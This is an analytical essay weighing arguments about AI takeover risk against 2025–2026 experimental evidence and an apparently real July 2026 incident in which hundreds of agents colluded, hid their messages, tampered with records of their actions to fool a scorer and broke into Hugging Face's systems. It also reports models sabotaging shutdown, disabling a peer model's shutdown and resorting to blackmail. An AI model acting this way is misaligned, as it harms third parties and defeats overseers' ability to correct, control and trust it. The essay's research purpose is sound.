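The most important prediction is about what an AI will do when it really can take over, and no one can test that in advance. MIRI acknowledges that theories about it "can fundamentally only be tested once". That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of disaster. It is also a problem for Barnett and colleagues, whose confidence that AIs will keep behaving well is just as untested.

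### The first try that counts

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the gap "between before and after" the central difficulty. Before it, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill us, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

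Adler, reviewing the book, compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, and a single mistake can destroy the craft, as apparently happened to the Mars Polar Lander. MIRI compares it to trying to learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching, which wouldn't tell you anything.

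Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage. If people used genetic engineering to make humans smarter over many generations, they would also have time to notice and correct problems. OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, observed what went wrong and fixed it. People who expect a sudden leap in AI sometimes cite the explosive growth of human abilities, but *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes that growth to circumstances peculiar to evolution.

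The book's website had answered the objection about slow progress with a dragon analogy. If people tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, it would hardly matter how fast the dragons grew up, because once mature they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". This restates the claim without answering the objection, because it assumes that the dragons stay unfriendly, hide it well and act together at the right moment.

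A better defence of the claim is that, however gradual progress is, there must be a first time when AIs are able to win, if they ever are. If progress is slow, the AIs just before that point will have almost the same abilities as those just after it, so developers will not face an unfamiliar machine. But the later AIs will have an opportunity to win that the earlier ones lacked, so Bostrom's treacherous turn is still possible. Experience with GPT-5 cannot rule it out, because GPT-5 never had that opportunity.

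However, as Adamczewski argued, slow progress makes it likely that weaker AIs would try too soon and get caught. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a young AI might act prematurely because people could build a rival at any time. Failed attempts would give people some of the warning that the single-try claim rules out, though people might not act on it.

### MacAskill and the question of confidence

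The philosopher William MacAskill has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, and he wants society to be able to slow AI development down. But he was disappointed by the book, and thinks it skips the most important period, in which AIs go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thinks enormous amounts of AI labour could go into alignment research during that period, and people would learn what the first superintelligences are likely to be like. He would ask first whether humans can align or control an AI slightly less capable than themselves, then whether humans and that AI together can manage the next one, and so on.

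A chain like this has to be very reliable. Ten such steps, each with a 99% chance of success, would all succeed about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that would fall to about 60%. The real chance could be higher if people caught failures and tried again, or lower if each AI passed hidden faults on to the next.

In a long reply to MacAskill, Bensinger argued that nobody should be confident that progress will stay gradual, which is a fair answer to anyone whose hopes depend on it. He pointed out that the book's disaster story does not need a sudden leap, because AI progress in it stalls at around human level. So Yudkowsky and Soares did not overlook slow progress, but a story cannot show that the disaster is likely. Bensinger also compared gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one, and extra time to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead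 into gold. Both comparisons hold only if the task is hopeless with anything like present methods, which MacAskill disputes.

A commenter on MIRI's essay argued more modestly that working out whether a takeover was likely would be far more complicated if people had three years to work with AIs of nearly human ability before those AIs became clearly superintelligent. The commenter would have been less critical if the essay had concluded only that AI poses very large risks and that our survival is uncertain.

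Bensinger came close to defending that weaker conclusion. He listed what he thought would have to go right on MacAskill's view, and said it would be hard to be more than 90% confident that all of it would. He argued that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. MacAskill said he did not hold several of the views on the list, and replied that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin.

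He is right about that. Showing that optimists cannot rule out disaster may be enough to justify stopping, but to justify the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rule out almost every way of surviving. Suppose extinction requires an AI to have the wrong motives, those motives to make killing us worthwhile, and people to fail to stop or correct it in time. For the overall probability to be 90%, these three conditions must have an average probability of nearly 97%, each given the ones before it. The comparison with evolution makes the first condition more believable, but evolution is only one example, and of a different process, so it cannot bring the probability anywhere near 97%.

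## 2025 to 2026: what tests of AI models show

Tests on AI models are more direct evidence than human evolution, because the models come from the kind of training whose results are in dispute. Researchers have looked for signs that models pursue instrumental goals, and have measured whether their mistakes are consistently in the same direction. There is also evidence that nobody had planned to collect. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's models joined an attack on another company's computers during a test.

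### Shutting down a model in the middle of a quiz

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of easy maths problems in a simulated computer environment. Partway through, the models saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the problems. It sometimes did so even when it had been told beforehand that it might be shut down and should comply. But according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), most of the results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

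*Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a less alarming explanation of the resistance to shutdown. The team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment and read its reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. Gemini treated the maths problems as its main job and often suspected that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. When the team stated clearly in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. The models also always complied when instructed to shut down only after finishing the problems.

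One of the investigators compared the test to an escape room. If a voice announced that taking the key would end the game early, most players would assume the announcement was part of the game. A reader found the original instructions clearer than that, and argued that someone taking a maths quiz would not hide the pen after being told to let go of it if anyone tried to take it.

Other readers doubted that the team's explanation competes with instrumental convergence. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its maths problems behaves like Russell's coffee robot, which would resist shutdown even with no wish to survive. A defender of the team's explanation replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, developers can add limits in plain language and say that the limits come first. Developers would have much more to fear from a model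 that carried a goal of its own from one conversation to the next.

Both sides are right about the experiment. The models detected that shutdown would stop them from finishing, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. But a clear instruction outweighed the gain from resisting, much as LeCun's penalty would outweigh the coffee robot's reason to disable the human. Developers may not be able to give such instructions for every case. The defender conceded that a general order to obey the user's intent would probably not have stopped the resistance, because the model had misinterpreted that intent.

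Unclear instructions also do not explain every result of this kind. One reader pointed to a study by Anthropic in which most models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have shared their goals. In the passage the reader quoted, Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

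*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes the claim that some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist it when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's quiz is reasonable evidence for the first claim but poor evidence for the second, because nothing that matters to people was at stake when a model evaded a shutdown script to answer another maths problem.

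### Models that protect other models

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested one model while another faced shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had a history of friendly interactions.

A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was, and that business customers rarely write such prompts. That would suggest that the design of the tests caused the earlier results. But Dawn Song, a computer scientist on the Berkeley and Santa Cruz project, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the models' goals.

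The reason a model would protect another one is unclear. It might do so to get help in return, which would make the other model's survival an instrumental goal. It might also have learned something like loyalty from human writing, in which friends often rescue each other. That loyalty would be a value nobody chose, so the behaviour would instead support the argument from capability and unknown goals. Counting how often models disable the switch cannot show which explanation is right.

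### Does more training make it worse?

If instrumental goals help an AI to succeed, training that rewards success might strengthen them. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores the model's answers, for example by comparing them with known answers to maths problems.

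The researchers used a benchmark called InstrumentalEval, whose 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and other deception. They gave the tasks to 16 versions of the model. A second model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and the researchers counted every answer that scored at least 0.5.

| Stage of training | Instrumental answers out of 76 |
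|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 (25%) |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 29 (38%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 (22%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 13 (17%) |
| Final version | 9 (12%) |

The rate of instrumental answers rose at first, then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the first version and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on 3. The rate for a larger model in the same family fell from 36% to 22%, though the researchers tested only its first and last versions.

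This result counts against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning brings more instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking only whether a sum is right gives a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. That explanation may not apply to other kinds of training. One reader of the Google DeepMind post expected instrumental reasoning to become stronger as developers trained models on long projects, and short maths and coding problems do not test that. The larger model also gave more instrumental answers than the smaller one at both stages, so instrumental behaviour may increase with model size.

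The scores are rough. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the step where the rate peaked. Some tasks come close to asking for the behaviour they measure. In one, an AI is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks it to include any steps that people might not notice. The researchers found that harmful wording did not explain the rise and fall. But the benchmark records only what a model writes, not what it would do, and a model might stop writing about deception without becoming more honest.

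### The break-in at Hugging Face

Quizzes and questionnaires put models in invented situations, but in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into real computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

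Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

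Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI says in its report on the incident that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to detect it. They therefore worked together to avoid detection, including by tampering with records of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face was mostly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

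The investigators had an AI model review the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model counted 97 that sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 that sought solutions or other agents' records, 66 that sought shared infrastructure or login details more broadly, and 21 that sought to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these counts carefully. Even so, the agents' behavior is the best real example yet of what Omohundro and Bostrom described. The agents had many different tasks, and nobody had asked them to collect login details or find allies. They converged on these goals because both would help with almost any of the tasks.

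The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

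OpenAI explains the incident mainly as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. During training, some agents had faced broken or impossible tasks, used unauthorised workarounds, and received rewards for doing so. This behaviour became more common as training continued. OpenAI adds that the models were very persistent and that messages from other agents drew them further from their tasks. When OpenAI gave models the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold.

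This explains where the agents' goal came from, but they still pursued instrumental goals once they had it. The incident is consistent with two explanations, and the difference between them matters mostly for what developers should do next. If rewards for cheating caused the behaviour, developers can fix the tasks and stop rewarding it. If any demanding goal would have the same effect on a sufficiently persistent agent, fixing the tasks will help only until the agent meets another obstacle.

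Some of the agents' behavior is hard to explain as an attempt to pass their own tests. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others useful information, and some ended their runs this way. One wrote "Sacrifice rational." Bostrom had said that software might care little about the survival of any one copy, but he meant copies that share a final goal, and these agents had separate tasks. OpenAI traces the habit of collaborating to training in which models worked together through an official tool. The habit apparently spread to situations where nobody had approved it.

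The incident supports the second of the three claims that Thorstad separates, for at least one current model, since hundreds of its copies pursued a kind of power when they could have given up. It is not evidence that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they tried to deceive automatic checks much more often than they tried to deceive people.

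Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a more worrying conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that after another jump of the same size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, recruit newer models to it and gradually gain control of the company. The growth in scale and cooperation is real, but growth in the agents' ambition is harder to measure, because nobody knows how far wanting to fool a scorer is from wanting to control a company, or whether training leads from one to the other.

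### Steady aim or hot mess

An AI that fails because it wants the wrong thing should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether this is how today's models fail. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 16. If a model outputs 10 half the time and 14 the other half, its average is 12, and its squared bias and variance are both 4.

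They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of this calculation.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. The extra time that harder questions take does not fully explain this, because long attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than short ones, although about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

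Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they improved more quickly at identifying where to go than at moving there reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the argument from instrumental convergence is weaker, because gathering power is useful to an agent only if it keeps the same goal for a long time. The argument from capability and unknown goals is less affected, but it also requires an AI coherent enough to do great harm.

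However, a model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model's error consists of 60 units of bias and 40 of variance, and a larger model's of 10 and 20. The larger model is half as erratic, but its error-incoherence is 67% rather than 40%, because bias fell by a larger proportion than variance. The measure also covers only errors, which can be random even in pursuit of a goal, as when a chess player who wants to win as much as anyone loses through random blunders.

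They also argue that very few of the possible ways a system like a language model could behave involve steadily pursuing a fixed goal. This is a counting argument, so Garfinkel's reply about aeroplanes with open windows applies to it just as it does to the counting arguments for disaster. Developers reward models for finishing long tasks, which favours steadiness.

The most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their tasks had clear right answers and that, they believe, training had not rewarded the models for the wrong thing. If training had done so, they would expect bias to dominate as models improved.

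That seems to have happened at Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents, some working for days, pursued the same unwanted aim, and OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason could be more likely to join in. This looks like bias rather than variance. But the agents were not independent. Of the 533 active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack, often without much thought about whether it would help them. The consistency therefore came partly from imitation, and a single agent might have drifted from the aim. Incoherence in individual models is less reassuring if groups of them can keep each other pursuing the same aim.

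### Reading what the agents were after

The agents reason in words, so investigators could study their motives. The agents were often very open about cheating, even while they tried to alter the records of what they had done. Before the investigation, Cotra had assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. The agents' reasoning showed that many already had a way to get answers and were more interested in the scorer, which would have been hard to guess from the attack alone.

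To that extent, researchers can work out current models' goals, but doing so here was difficult and left plenty of doubt. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

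The two reports also describe the agents' main motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while the investigators put learning about the scorer first. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because most agents expressed both interests and the investigators found the two hard to separate. But if careful readers of the agents' own words can disagree about what the agents wanted that week, nobody should expect to learn from those words what a model would want in a situation it has never faced.

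An agent's reasoning is mostly about its next steps. It may say that it wants login details to help the others, but not why it wants to help them. Often the agents had no clear idea how the attack would serve their purpose. Alparslan and colleagues also stress that an instrumental answer does not prove that the model has a matching goal, and that finding out would require looking inside the model.

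Even knowing what each part of a model's network responds to might not be enough to identify its goals. A reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested searching o3 for an internal pattern that becomes active whenever the model avoids shutdown. Finding one would show that different cases of resistance share a mechanism, but not whether the model resists to survive, to finish its work or to solve what it takes to be a puzzle. To identify a goal, researchers would need to know much more, namely how the parts of the network together choose between actions, including in situations that have not arisen yet.

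The evidence about predicting goals from training is worse for developers. OpenAI trained its models to complete tasks and to collaborate through an official tool, and some of them learned to cheat and to collaborate without permission. OpenAI discovered that both behaviours had been getting worse during training only when it went back through the models' reasoning afterwards. This supports the claim that developers cannot reliably choose an AI's goals, which the argument from capability and unknown goals depends on. It weakens the claim that developers cannot find out what those goals are, but only for models that express their motives in words, and only if somebody reads those words in time.

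### How far ahead, and how suddenly

Both arguments also depend on AI being able to overpower people, and the incident is some evidence of how close AI is to that. The agents found software flaws that the makers did not know about, gained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's systems, and copied some of its private code. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This supports Ngo's view that many copies working together could be as dangerous as one brilliant machine.

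The agents also made serious mistakes. They spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, because they had misunderstood how the scorer worked. They claimed to have found patterns from very little data and then had to withdraw the claims. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Some permanently crashed their own runs.

People also stopped the agents fairly easily. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13, and by July 25 OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model. Nothing in the two reports suggests that the agents fought to keep the model running. They could get past the defences of particular companies for a few days, in a test with some safeguards turned off, but this is very different from being able to defeat humanity.

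The incident also showed weaknesses in human oversight. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using a makeshift message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cybersecurity testing on July 7. Hugging Face's systems were under attack from July 11, but OpenAI did not detect the activity until July 19. An AI needs a smaller advantage over people who are not watching closely, so the capability gap depends on human attention as well as the AI's intelligence.

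The timing of these incidents is relevant to the dispute about sudden jumps. In May an agent tried and failed to get round its internet restrictions. Four days later another left a note asking for a file, and within two weeks agents had used shared information to reach the internet. By late June they had taken over an internal service, and in July they attacked Hugging Face. This counts against the idea that the first serious misbehaviour must come without warning. Garfinkel and Adamczewski predicted roughly this pattern, in which weaker attempts come first and leave traces that people can find. But the incidents do not support their hope that people would use the warning, because those who saw the early signs did not grasp how serious they were.

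The last step was also much faster than the earlier ones. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message on the July board, and within three days hundreds were working on the same attack. This happened because the models had found a way to communicate with each other, not because they had suddenly become more intelligent. What AIs can do together may therefore increase sharply even while each new model is only a little better than the last, and tests that measure one agent at a time could miss the increase.

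## 2026: the dispute over which argument carries the case

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26, 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face. In it, he tried to separate the good reasons for fearing AI from the bad ones. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than for its warnings. The dispute was over the warnings, where Amodei denies that instrumental convergence gives grounds to expect disaster and defends a version of the argument from capability and unknown goals. Several people more worried about AI than he is replied that he had attacked a view they do not hold.

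### A habit learned in training

Amodei places himself between two positions. The first is that an AI will never do anything dangerous unprompted, because its developers train it to do what people ask. Its supporters point out that nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner attacking people. Amodei thinks the deception, blackmail and cheating that researchers have seen in AI models refute this view. The second position is that training will inevitably lead powerful AI systems to seek power, and that these systems will disempower or destroy humanity, probably as a side effect.

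In his account of the reasoning behind the second position, the AI learns during training that power is useful, whereas in Bostrom's it works this out from its goal. Developers give it a huge variety of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and gaining power over its surroundings helps with many of them. The AI might come to like power for its own sake, much as Ngo suggested in 2020, or it might learn to approach every task in a way that leads it to seek power as a means. After release, it would treat the real world as another task.

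This is a claim about training, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it. For example, the small model that Alparslan and colleagues tested gave fewer instrumental answers after more reinforcement learning, but it was trained on short maths problems, which offer little reward for gaining power.

Amodei complains that people mistake this reasoning for proof. After more than a decade of working with AI systems, he distrusts neat stories about what a model will learn from millions of training environments, because they so often turn out to be wrong. That is a good reason not to be 90% sure of disaster, but it is an equally good reason to doubt hopeful stories, including his own expectation that a model with a good character will keep it in unfamiliar situations. He admits that nobody can know for sure that it will.

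He also rejects the assumption that an AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and will choose its actions purely by their consequences. He thinks a model absorbs a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from the human writing it first learns to predict, and that later training mostly strengthens some of these personas instead of creating a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model does not have to work out its methods from its goal.

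In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways too. According to Amodei, it had decided it must be a "bad person" and was behaving accordingly. Anthropic solved the problem by asking Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help researchers understand the environments, so cheating was no longer a sign of bad character.

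Nobody would have predicted this by reasoning that power is useful, and changing the wording would probably not have removed a motive based on the benefits of power. The experiment therefore supports Amodei's view of today's models. It is less reassuring about developers' ability to predict the effects of training, because it used Anthropic's real training environments.

### Many unlikely ways to go wrong

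The argument that Amodei accepts starts from the fact that training produces many kinds of unwanted behaviour, for many reasons. Some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as AI systems take on longer tasks, and some of it will be destructive. As the systems become more capable, the harm could spread from a few people to everyone. So building intelligent agents that nobody can reliably control is dangerous, even if no particular scenario for how it goes wrong is likely.

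Besides the AI that thinks it is playing a video game, he imagines one that has read many stories about machines rebelling and comes to expect that it will rebel too. Another takes moral arguments to extremes and decides that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals. Training might also produce a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a human. An AI might even seek power because it likes the role of evil mastermind, not because power would help it achieve something else.

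These stories sound far-fetched, as Amodei acknowledges, but his argument does not depend on any one of them. He thinks the training process probably contains a vast number of such traps, some of which developers may notice only when it is too late. Suppose there are 100 traps, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

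1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

With ten traps it would be about 1%, and with 1,000 about 63%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the calculation shows how someone can doubt every particular story of disaster and still think the overall risk is serious.

Amodei considers two reasons why developers might escape the traps. The first is that AI systems might keep each other in check, as people do. He answers that people vary enormously, whereas AI companies use similar methods and may build most of their systems from a few base models, which means many AIs could fail in the same way at once. The second is that companies test their models before release. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and when researchers altered a model's internals to make it believe nobody was testing it, it behaved worse.

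The same experiment gives some reason for hope, because the researchers could find and change what the model believed about its situation. Amodei wants to combine this kind of inspection with better training. In principle, he says, researchers who understood how a model works could deduce what it would do in situations they cannot test. That would remove much of the ignorance his own argument depends on.

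Amodei's argument also depends more on instrumental convergence than it seems to. An AI that set out to exterminate humanity because it thought it was playing a game would have to avoid shutdown, hide its plans and get hold of weapons or money. Amodei says such cases are not exactly power-seeking, which is true of the AI's motive, but the AI would still need power to carry out its plan. He does give up the claim that nearly every goal would lead a capable AI to take power from people, and with it the main reason for expecting a catastrophe by default.

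### One goal or a hundred

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the passage about a single narrow goal a "clear strawmanning" of the people Amodei was criticising. He quotes several of them, including Yudkowsky, who says that a superintelligence with one goal was only ever a simple example. An AI that counts paperclips is easier to describe than one that adds up paperclips, staples, giant mechanical clocks and a hundred other things, but Yudkowsky thinks the results would be exactly the same: "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything." Harlan Stewart complained that Amodei does not name the people he is answering and demands that they prove disaster will happen. Stewart thinks developers should have to prove that their project is safe.

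Someone else in the online discussion defended Amodei's description, arguing that an AI with a hundred simple goals would satisfy most of them fairly quickly and then turn nearly everything into whatever it could still use more of. It would therefore behave as if it had a single narrow goal. The commenter thought Amodei's only mistake was to call this a hidden assumption, because his opponents had argued for it openly.

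Amodei is wrong that the argument from instrumental convergence requires an AI with just one goal, but right that it requires an AI that chooses its actions largely by their consequences. Yudkowsky's reply about the number of goals does not defend the second assumption.

We can test the reply itself with a small calculation. Suppose an AI controls all the world's resources and divides them between an aim of its own, which gets a share *a*, and human welfare, which gets a share *h*. The two shares add up to 1, and the AI values the result at

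√a + w√h.

The square roots mean that each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before, and *w* measures how much the AI cares about us. The AI has found the best division when it can gain nothing by moving a little more to either side. This happens when h = w² × a, so our share is

h = w² / (1 + w²).

| How much the AI cares about us (*w*) | Our share of the resources |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing |
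| 0.01 | about 0.01% |
| 0.1 | about 1% |
| 1 | 50% |

Yudkowsky is right that if *w* is 0, we get nothing, whether the AI spends everything on paperclips or divides it between paperclips, staples and clocks. But adding even a weak concern for people to the AI's goals would matter a great deal.

Unrelated goals would then matter too, because they would reduce our share. If the AI had 100 of them, each as important to it as the first, our share would be w² / (100 + w²), or about 0.01% when *w* is 0.1. That might still be plenty, since only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. In the original calculation, a *w* of about 0.00002 would be enough to leave us that fraction of whatever the AI controlled.

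This generosity comes from the square roots. If the AI valued the result at a + wh, each extra unit of resources would be worth as much to it as the last. Giving us a unit would subtract 1 from the total and add *w*, so the AI would give us nothing unless *w* was at least 1. An AI like that might care about us slightly and still let us die. An AI whose concern for people was strong at first, but fully satisfied once eight billion of them were comfortable, might look after us and turn the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. It would look monomaniacal to an astronomer even though humanity had survived.

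In all these cases the AI has already taken control, and we live on whatever it chooses to give us. If the AI cares a little about humans, that might therefore prevent extinction but not the permanent loss of control, which is also a danger under both arguments.

### Care for the wrong thing

We also have to ask what *h* stands for. Like the AI that learned to paint a barn, one trained to care about human welfare might really care about something that merely accompanied it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) gives examples of how this could go wrong. He calls algorithms that search for the best way to achieve an objective "ruthless-ifiers". They turn the harmless idea that it is good if a person is happy into an effort to maximise the probability that the person is happy, which might mean forcibly drugging them.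 "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

Suppose an AI cares about satisfied users, and the resources that keep one living person satisfied could instead run ten simple programs that the AI counts as satisfied users. It would then spend all of *h* on the programs. Even if *w* were 1, so that half of everything went to what the developers had called human welfare, no people would be left.

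The calculation about shares therefore gives us hope only if the AI cares about the right thing. Developers may have trouble checking this, because an AI that cares about the wrong thing will still look after people for as long as they are the best way to get it. But an AI would not inevitably replace people when a better substitute appeared. Parents do not exchange their children for dolls that smile more often, because they love those particular children.

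Anthropic is trying to produce something closer to that kind of attachment. It trains Claude on a "constitution" that explains its values and describes the sort of ethical person it should be, rather than giving it only a list of rules. Amodei reports that training at the level of character has generalised surprisingly well. That is some evidence against Byrnes's prediction, but it comes from models that cannot yet replace people with anything the models would like better.

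### Imitators and consequentialists

Byrnes accepts that today's language models are not ruthless, so their good behaviour does not contradict his view. He begins by asking how an AI could do something impressive, such as founding an innovative company and running it for years. Such an AI would not be choosing its actions at random, and he thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how it finds actions that work. It may have learned to predict what a skilled person would do and then do the same, or it may be a consequentialist, which has desires about the future and searches for ways to fulfil them.

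An AI that imitates people will be about as considerate as people. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities by imitating people. But he expects a consequentialist AI to be ruthless unless its programmers find a way to prevent it, and he says nobody yet knows how.

Byrnes then argues that superintelligence has to be of the second kind. If language models keep relying on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond what people have already written, and someone will reach superintelligence by another method. If someone does take language models to superintelligence, it will be by making them consequentialists. He considers the first possibility more likely, but expects a ruthless superintelligence in both cases.

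In a discussion of the essay, Byrnes supported this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box. Humanity was in a similar position on Earth, and it invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying the answers. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that their errors would pile up unless they kept ideas based on their results. If they did, what they had originally learned from people would matter less with every century.

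But this example also counts against Byrnes, because by his own account the humans in it made their progress through consequentialist thinking, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, and that programmers would have to work out how to give AI something similar. A reader suggested that language models might pick up these instincts by imitating people and keep them while reinforcement learning made the models more capable. The reader defended this only for the sake of argument, and expected developers to create ruthless consequentialists by accident unless the developers were very skilful or lucky.

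The agents that attacked Hugging Face are mixed evidence. Their persistence is what Byrnes would expect as developers rely less on imitation. However, some of them gave up their own chances of success to help agents with different tasks, and it is hard to see why a ruthless consequentialist would do that.

### Would a harmless AI be any use?

Mowshowitz thinks that an AI would have reason to seek power even if it were not a consequentialist, because power helps with every goal it does not directly contradict and is especially useful to an agent still unsure of its final goal. He argues that an AI guided by virtues or moral rules would also conclude that it should become more powerful. He expects the complicated psychology of present models to disappear as they improve, because he sees it as a way of coping with their limitations.

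He adds that an AI with moral rules would pursue power within those rules, a point that matters more than he acknowledges. An AI with a firm rule against taking power from people could still earn money, learn new skills and gain influence by being helpful, without threatening anyone. His argument supports the claim that many capable agents would seek some power, but Thorstad's third claim, which concerns seeking enough power to disempower humanity, needs further support.

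Another critic argued that an AI without a tendency to seek power would not be powerful enough to do what people want. Even if someone built a capable AI without this tendency, someone else could build a stronger one that had it.

A defender of Amodei answered with the example of an AI that writes software. It might understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a program, but still just write the program. Its training would have shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written. People, too, often accept an argument's logic without feeling any urge to act on it. The defender admitted that some achievements, such as landing people on the Moon, do require reasoning from ends to means, and would not want to risk building AGI based on this argument alone.

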